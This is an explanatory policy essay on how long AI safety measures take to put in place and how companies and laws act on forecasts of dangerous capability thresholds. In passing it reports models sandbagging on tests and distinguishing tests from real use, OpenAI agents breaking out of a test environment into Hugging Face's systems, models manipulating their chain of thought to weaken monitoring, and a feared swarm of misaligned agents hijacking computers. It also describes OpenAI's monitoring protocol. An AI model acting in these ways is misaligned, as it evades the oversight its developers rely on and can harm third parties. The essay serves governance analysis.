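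One proposed measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Frontier models can take up terabytes of storage. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice even if every other defence has failed.

The Task Force is mainly concerned about a company that is close to fully automating AI research. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, level 5 will arrive a year or two late even on the Task Force's schedule.

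New buildings add their own delays. Crowell, a law firm that advises on construction, warns that transformers, switchgear, generators and specialised cooling equipment can each take more than 24 months to reach a data centre site. Developers do open large sites faster than that, which suggests that someone ordered the equipment well before construction began.

Lead times for building tests of dangerous abilities are harder to find. METR's time-horizon suite offers a rough guide. METR published it in March 2025, revised it in January 2026 and expanded it in November 2026, so the versions were about ten months apart. Those gaps include time spent on other work. But tests take longer to build as models improve, because the tasks get longer and someone has to time people doing them. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take 60 person-months. Reviews by outsiders are quicker.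 METR's assessment of Anthropic took about three months from the start of work to publication.

Laws take the longest, though Bengio and colleagues say only that major ones take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to a BISI briefing on the review by Bengio and colleagues. That is over five years, but the rules for general-purpose models took less time because negotiators added them after the proposal.

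The last column below applies these lead times to the invented forecast, which has a median of 12 months. Each measure would need its own forecast because each guards against a different danger, so the column shows only the effect of the lead time.

| Measure | Lead time | Chance of being late if work starts today |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment of a developer | About 3 months | 2% |
| Switching on level 5 security once the groundwork exists (the Task Force's aim) | 6 months | 16% |
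| New version of a test suite | About 10 months | 39% |
| Most urgent weight-security measures | About 1 year | 50% |
| Electrical and cooling equipment for a new site | Over 24 months | Over 84% |
| Level 5 security from scratch | Perhaps 5 years | 99% |
| Major law, judging by the AI Act | Over 5 years | 99% |

Companies can shorten these times by overlapping the work. In a report published by the research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues (2024) generally advise finishing one security level before paying for the next. But they advise a company that must move up several levels within a few years to identify the slow parts of the higher levels and start them alongside the easy work.

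### Measured ability, forecast or compute as the trigger

A company or government can decide in advance what will make it start a safety measure. It could wait until a test shows that a model has the relevant ability, or it could act when the forecast probability of that ability passes a set level or when a training run passes a set amount of compute.

A measured ability is the strongest evidence and the hardest to dismiss, but it comes late. If a developer starts work only when a test shows the danger, the model goes unprotected for *D* + *L*, or 10 months in the example if noticing takes two months. Tests can also miss the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Some tests are hard to run safely because the tester would have to get the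 model to do part of the work of making a weapon.

Developers can gain time by setting the trigger below the dangerous level of ability, but how far below depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the danger begins at a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by 14 points a year. A measure that takes eight months to put in place then needs a trigger about 9 points lower. If the pace doubles, those 9 points last only about four months. A company that sets its margin in points has to recalculate it whenever the pace changes.

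Building secure sites or passing laws requires several years' notice, and forecasts are the only trigger that can give it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. But a forecast can be wrong in either direction, and its author may have something to gain from the answer. It can also miss an ability that nobody thought to ask about. Because forecasts are judgements, a company that doesn't want to act can always find a less alarming one.

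Compute is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so it has at least the length of the run to prepare. But compute is a poor guide to any particular danger, since a model trained mainly on hacking exercises could use as much as one trained mainly on novels. Fixed limits also go out of date. If methods improve threefold a year, the same ability takes a ninth of the compute after two years, so a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 10<sup>25</sup> to catch equally capable models. Bengio and colleagues add that a limit on training compute doesn't count the extra compute a model can use per answer. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a limit set between the two would have caught only the older and weaker model.

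*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and regulators with the resources to act early and expand their response later. For a compute limit, that would mean lowering it on a regular schedule. Even then, compute is better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are dangerous.

Whether developers start a safety measure on a forecast or wait for a test result should depend on how long the measure takes to put in place. A filter that takes three weeks to adjust can wait for a test result, but a shielded data centre takes too long to build, so developers have to begin the groundwork based on a forecast. They can then use a later test to decide when to move the model's weights in.

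### The cost of acting too early

The accepted chance of being late should reflect what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that every month the measure runs before anyone needs it costs *c*, and every month it is late costs *h*. The expected total is lowest when the chance of being late is

α = *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If each month of starting late is nine times as bad as each month of starting early, α is 10%. In the main example, today is the ideal start date when a month late is about 2.6 times as bad as a month early. If the ratio is higher, the developer should already have started, and needs to speed up or hold the model back.

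The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is wrong for theft. Nevo and colleagues count at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A company can't undo a leak by securing its systems a month later, so α should be lower for weight security than a monthly average would suggest.

Acting early also has drawbacks. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each protected set of systems in a single building and moving large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could prevent developers from spreading a training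 run across distant sites, as some want to do.

The Task Force therefore separates building the protection from switching it on. A company would pay for facilities, hardware and staff vetting early, but restrict daily work only after it decided to activate the protection, which would take up to six months. On the invented forecast, a six-month activation that starts today has a 16% chance of being late, while a five-year project would almost certainly be late. The drawback is that some of the facilities may be unnecessary or wrongly designed.

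Governments face the same trade-off, known as the evidence dilemma, with less information. Acting early can entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence partly to gaps in the science and partly to developers' reluctance to share what they know. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review, warned that a sudden leap in ability could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

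*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise the rules. This suits measures that are easy to change, such as a filter or a testing requirement. It works less well for a law, because revising it may take as long as passing it did.

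*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes the more practical suggestion of starting with rules that produce information. Requiring companies to report test results and incidents costs little if the danger turns out to be distant. It also reduces *D* and improves the forecast on which later, more expensive decisions depend. Such rules should therefore come first, but they don't protect anyone by themselves, so a government that adopts them still has to decide on measures that do.

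### If social change sets the pace

The calculation so far assumes that harm begins when capabilities cross a threshold. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that, for society as a whole, the important delays come after that point. They consider AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

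To include this in the calculation, one can add an adoption delay *A* between the crossing and the harm:

latest start = *q*<sub>α</sub> + *A* − *L*

Suppose the harm comes from hospitals depending too heavily on AI, and hospitals take three years to adopt it. Under the invented forecast, if we accept a 10% chance of being late, work on a measure that takes 8 months can wait 33 months. For break-ins, *A* is close to zero because one capable attacker is enough, so work on the same measure should have started three months ago. Theft of weights and automated AI research inside a company don't depend on wide adoption either. So even someone who fully accepts the argument about slow social change should start on these dangers first.

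However, slow organisations also take a long time to protect themselves. If preparing the hospitals takes four years instead of eight months, the latest start date is 7 months ago instead of 33 months from now. The think tank IFP expects attackers to adopt new AI tools quickly, while defenders often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can use theirs. Measures that require many institutions to change, such as replacing old software in hospitals and power companies, should therefore be among the first to start.

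That fits Kapoor and colleagues' priorities. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, one developer's filters protect the public only until an unfiltered model can do the same things. A developer can add a filter in weeks or months, but it can't carry out resilience measures such as replacing a hospital's computers.

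The view is a weaker guide to what happens inside AI companies, which are small, rich and unusually quick to adopt their own tools. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of automated AI research seriously and plan to test it regularly with open-ended projects. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. That is a good reason to doubt the earliest dates for full automation. But even if full automation did not arrive until the end of 2029, security work that takes three years or more would still have to start now.

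## What companies and laws require when a forecast nears a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. A model can improve substantially between tests, so each framework also has to deal with abilities that nobody has measured yet. The companies first did this with fixed intervals between tests and fixed margins, but have since replaced most of these with judgement.

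### From fixed intervals to judgement

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of later training.

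If effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, an *F*-fold increase takes 12 × ln *F* / ln *G* months. The table's rate of 15-fold a year is only an illustration. The other two rates come from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, or 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles.

| Growth per year | Time for a twofold increase | Fourfold | Sixfold | Increase in six months |
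|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3-fold |
| 15-fold | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 3.9-fold |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9-fold |

At 15-fold growth, OpenAI's interval lasted about three months and Anthropic's about six. Faster progress shortens an interval set in compute but not one set in months. Suppose a company tests every six months and keeps a sixfold margin. At the two slower rates, a model that was outside the margin at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. At 81-fold growth, it could cross the whole margin between tests.

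Anthropic had trouble keeping to the fixed numbers in its policy. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing its latest tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. The change was reasonable because hurried tests tend to miss abilities, but it came in October 2024, just as progress was speeding up. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area around the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

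| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests at every fourfold increase and every three months, with a sixfold margin | July 2026: a risk report every three to six months, with no numerical margin |
| OpenAI | Tests at every twofold increase | April 2025: tests before each major release, and during training if forecasts justify them |
| Google DeepMind | Tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of later training | February 2025: periodic tests, with an alert level meant to give warning before the next round |

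Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This covers the gap between reports, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision.

### When a forecast is enough to act on

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) described how the company would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect" against catastrophic risks, with forecasts meant to give it lead time for safety measures. Under the 2025 version, a forecast can justify testing a model partway through training. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. The company also promises extreme caution, with extra safeguards during development, for models "forecasted to reach Critical", the higher of its two levels of dangerous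 ability.

None of these rules contains a probability or a date. If "likely" means more likely than not, OpenAI would in effect plan from the median date, which is too late for a safeguard that takes months to build.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required staff to forecast how much test results would rise from further training and better elicitation before the next full round of testing. This forecast was modest and checkable. The July 2026 policy no longer includes it in the list of what a risk report must contain.

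However, one of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, now depends partly on a forecast. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" progress at least twice as fast as it would see without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

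METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, puts the company close to this threshold or past it. The wording allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling without waiting years for a clear measurement. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions are met, and crossing the threshold does not oblige it to stop. Its main firm obligation is to get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions.

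### Promises that became conditional

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy made a stronger commitment than version 3.0, released in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

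Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. That could be true, but making a pause depend on competitors also makes the policy much harder to predict from outside. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Predicting whether it will pause therefore now requires forecasting its rivals' models too.

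OpenAI made a similar change. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high" risk models with appropriate safeguards. The old limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this change is smaller than it sounds. The bigger change is that OpenAI may now relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

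The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible but criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and its own leaders decide what is sufficient.

### What the law requires

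The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to forecast. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

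The Code also requires companies to set a safety margin that takes into account how much a model could improve after the assessment, whether testers failed to bring out its full abilities, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This would make a company's forecasting record relevant to how cautious it has to be. But the Code gives no formula for the margin, and it lets companies publish only a summary of their frameworks. The regulator may therefore see forecasts that include dates, but outsiders can't score them.

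American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to predict when its next model will cross a threshold.

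In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The framework's risk tiers cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for these laws. This weakens California's law, because the state can hold a company to its own framework, but the company can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

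### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers have several times strengthened their safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It could act quickly because much of the work was already under way. In October 2024 it had published plans for filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations, and tighter control over access to the model's weights.

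On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing the model under ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. The company called this a minor revision, but it shows that a company can meet a deadline partly by narrowing what the standard requires.

OpenAI has publicly warned of three approaching thresholds. It classes abilities as "High" if they significantly increase existing dangers, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons, and as "Critical" if they could create a new kind of danger.

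| Public notice | Threshold | First system OpenAI treated as past it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | High, biology | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 4 weeks |
| December 2025 | High, hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 8 weeks |
| August 2026 | Critical, hacking | Astra, September 2026 | 3½ weeks |

For the first two systems, OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence. All three notices were useful warnings, and none was a false alarm according to OpenAI's own later classification. But they gave outsiders only one to two months, which is too little time for a hospital or power company to replace its old software.

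### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

The third notice had the largest consequences. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI paused all work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

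OpenAI also had reason to hurry because its agents had broken out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI was running smaller experiments to test the safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved.

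In OpenAI's new monitoring system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. That is expensive, but it would not delay the company much. Even if OpenAI monitored all its compute, it would make up the loss in two months if its compute tripled every year.

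On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, so its precaution had been justified. It released the model two days later. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update its rules before any model reached this level, and had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It was still planning the revision two weeks before it confirmed that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards, but it seems to have worked out the standard for adequate ones while the model was already in use inside the company.

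The restrictions reduced OpenAI's total computing only slightly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips in the analysis fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, and that the total fell by about 2%.

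The restriction was meant to contain one model, so this was not a security failure. But such restrictions may not slow a company down, because researchers can use the freed chips to improve other models or to test ideas that will later go into the restricted one. A rule meant to slow progress has to limit the company's total work on new capabilities as well as its use of a particular model.

OpenAI later argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to become a safety case, a detailed argument backed by evidence, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. This would move the decision from the end of training to before and during it, when a forecast is more useful because there is no finished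 model to test.

### How long a finding of low risk lasts

A safety case can rest on strong safeguards or on the model's limited capabilities. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

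Anthropic's policy allows an initial safety case to rely heavily on a model's limitations. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company expects to need restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model won't deceive or sabotage people. Nobody knows exactly when the argument from limitations stops working.

Suppose METR's conclusion would hold for any model up to 10 points (an invented margin) above Anthropic's July models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the old pace of 14 points a year, the conclusion would hold until about the end of March 2027. At twice that pace, it would hold until late November 2026, about a month after METR published it.

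The reporting schedule has the same problem. Anthropic can leave six months between risk reports, and each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a conclusion may be seven months old when the next one replaces it. In that time, the leading models would gain about 8 points at the old pace and 16 at double that pace. Anthropic promises extra analyses for riskier models, which shorten this gap if it recognises the risk in time. It would help if every finding of low risk came with the test result or level of ability at which it no longer applies.

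Conclusions that depend on safeguards can also become outdated. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before acting. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of progress.

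### Proposals to slow development

If safety work can't keep up, a company can slow the development of its models, which supporters call "pacing". The biggest question in the debate over pacing is whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI, according to Noahpinion, an economics blog that published an analysis by the Institute for Progress.

Dario Amodei argued in his September essay that slowing down would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about deception or loss of control and researchers could have done little with extra time. He said today's models show these problems clearly enough to study, and that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried, without giving a probability, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet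 with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with access like an employee's, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with other governments. In November, he proposed legislation that would add risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of self-improvement. He still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

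Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is a small speed limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer almost indescribably inadequate. He supposed that after self-improvement takes off, it might take six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level. On that assumption, waiting 14 days in each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

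The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast new models arrive. This table shows the most that a wait could reduce the pace, assuming that all progress stops while it lasts:

| Time to develop each model without a wait | Reduction from a 14-day wait | Reduction from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 29% |
| 60 days | 19% | 56% |
| 14 days | 50% | 84% |

The actual reductions would be smaller, because people and older models keep working during the wait. Häggström is therefore right that 14 days does little to slow progress at close to today's pace. But a fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up, which makes it useful against runaway self-improvement. With a 14-day wait in every generation, a company could build at most about 26 generations a year if each depended on the last. That would still leave safety researchers far too little time to study each model. A 75-day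 wait would limit the company to fewer than five generations a year.

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run may do more in the short term. In six weeks, the index would rise about 2 points at the old pace and 3 at double the pace. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security during the delay and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Six weeks is much too short to build a secure data centre, but it is enough to repair known weaknesses if a company has already decided how to use the time.

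In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that companies agree on a series of rising limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

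One proposed common measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 1.68 has a perplexity of about 5.4, and lower is better. Developers can predict loss long before a large run ends, so they could tell in advance that a model was likely to reach a threshold. But perplexity, like loss, is a poor guide to specific dangers such as hacking. Scores are also comparable only if every company uses the same text and corrects for differences in how models divide it into tokens. A company could use a perplexity limit to decide when to test more thoroughly, but it would also need direct tests of dangerous abilities.

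Slowing down alone also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours joint action by companies, backed by governments that change incentives and help with monitoring. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

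Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until such rules exist, but he also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. Companies can do both only if they can build defensive systems without advancing dangerous abilities as fast, but a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A pacing agreement would therefore have to specify which research may continue during a slowdown and give outside evaluators enough access to check that companies comply.
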